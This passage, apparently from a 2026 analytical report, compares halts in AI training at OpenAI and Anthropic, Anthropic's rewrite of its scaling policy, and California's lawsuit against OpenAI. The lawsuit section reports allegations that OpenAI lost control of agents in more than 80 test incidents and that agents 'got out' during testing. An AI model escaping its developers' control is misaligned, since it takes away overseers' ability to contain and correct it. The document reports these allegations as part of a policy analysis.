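No authority ordered any of these halts, whereas in June the US government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

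| Halt | Part played by a threshold | What mainly decided it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Rating came after the first pauses | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; largest run still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's work on Astra, August | Possible Critical rating | The threshold, soon after the attack | Until each job met new security rules |
| Anthropic's training, summer | None known | Incidents in testing | Several weeks |
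| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal standard for alignment | Judgement of safety staff and management | Never released; successor came in November |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November | New standard, set at about the same time | Chief executive's judgement | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's general releases, November | None known | Chief executive's judgement | Until misuse filters improve |

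Outside pressure probably contributed to all six cases, but it is hard to say how much. The best evidence that a threshold had an effect comes from the work on Astra, where OpenAI's rules changed on the day of the rating. In the other cases, an accident or a worried executive seems to have had more influence than a threshold.

### How Anthropic loosened its scaling policy

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release. The policy made one exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger.

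In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to stop alone.

| | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or hold back the model | No automatic pause; delay considered mainly if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic's own commitment | Largely recommendations for the whole industry |
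| Public reporting | Mostly tied to particular models | Regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and it would lose the position from which it does safety research. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a warning would convince few people outside the company. It added that governments had not passed the binding rules it had hoped for, and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against a foreign state's best hackers, might be impossible for any company without government help.

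These are serious reasons, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also gave the first one, writing that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. But a company needs a rule that makes it stop mainly when it faces competition. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

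Anthropic later stopped training twice under the looser policy. The old promise may have been unnecessary, since the company's leaders stopped when they saw a reason to, or the old policy might have required earlier or longer halts. There is no way to check. The change matters most to an employee who thinks a training run is unsafe. Before February she could point to a written commitment and ask why the company wasn't following it, whereas now she is more likely to have to persuade Amodei.

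In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral". He thinks a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

### California's suit against OpenAI

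A voluntary rule can still have legal consequences once a company publishes it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the EU's code of practice also calls for a framework. In May 2026 OpenAI responded with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says explains how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. It acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

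Having two documents lets the company update its own methods without redrafting a legal text, but it may also limit what a regulator can enforce. If the summer's pauses rested on promises found only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that SB 53 doesn't require the company to pause again.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. He relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The claims that Xinhua lists don't include a breach of SB 53.

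SB 53 does not easily cover the attack. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and an intrusion that reached five datasets is far below that. The older laws have no such minimum, and under them Bonta can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, regardless of which document contained the promises.

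Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California alleges in the complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the traffic in May was one of many signs that somebody could have followed up. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

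The suit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the company and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company deceived. If they did so here, a million deceived users would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

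Naming the foundation as a defendant is pointed, because Bonta's own agreement with OpenAI confirmed its safety committee's power to halt releases. That power would have been of limited use here because the agents got out during testing, before there was a release to halt. However, the committee could have required safer test procedures if it had known about the problem.

The suit could also make developers more careful about what they promise. OpenAI voluntarily published its rule about pausing after 30 minutes, and a prosecutor could quote it in a complaint if the company broke it. A competitor that published no such rule would be safer from a charge of deception, but not from a charge of creating a nuisance.

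Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. In September he had compared outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank regulators. The political communication scholar David Karpf objected that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Lifland supports letting the government block models but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements about risk. He prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could presumably check compliance with those limits without deciding whether a model is honest.

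Bonta may get a version of this sooner through the court, which he has asked to order OpenAI to change its practices. If a judge ordered the company to pause any test after an unexplained alert, the engineers on call who paused it would be carrying out a legal duty, and a manager who told them to keep it running could put OpenAI in contempt of court.
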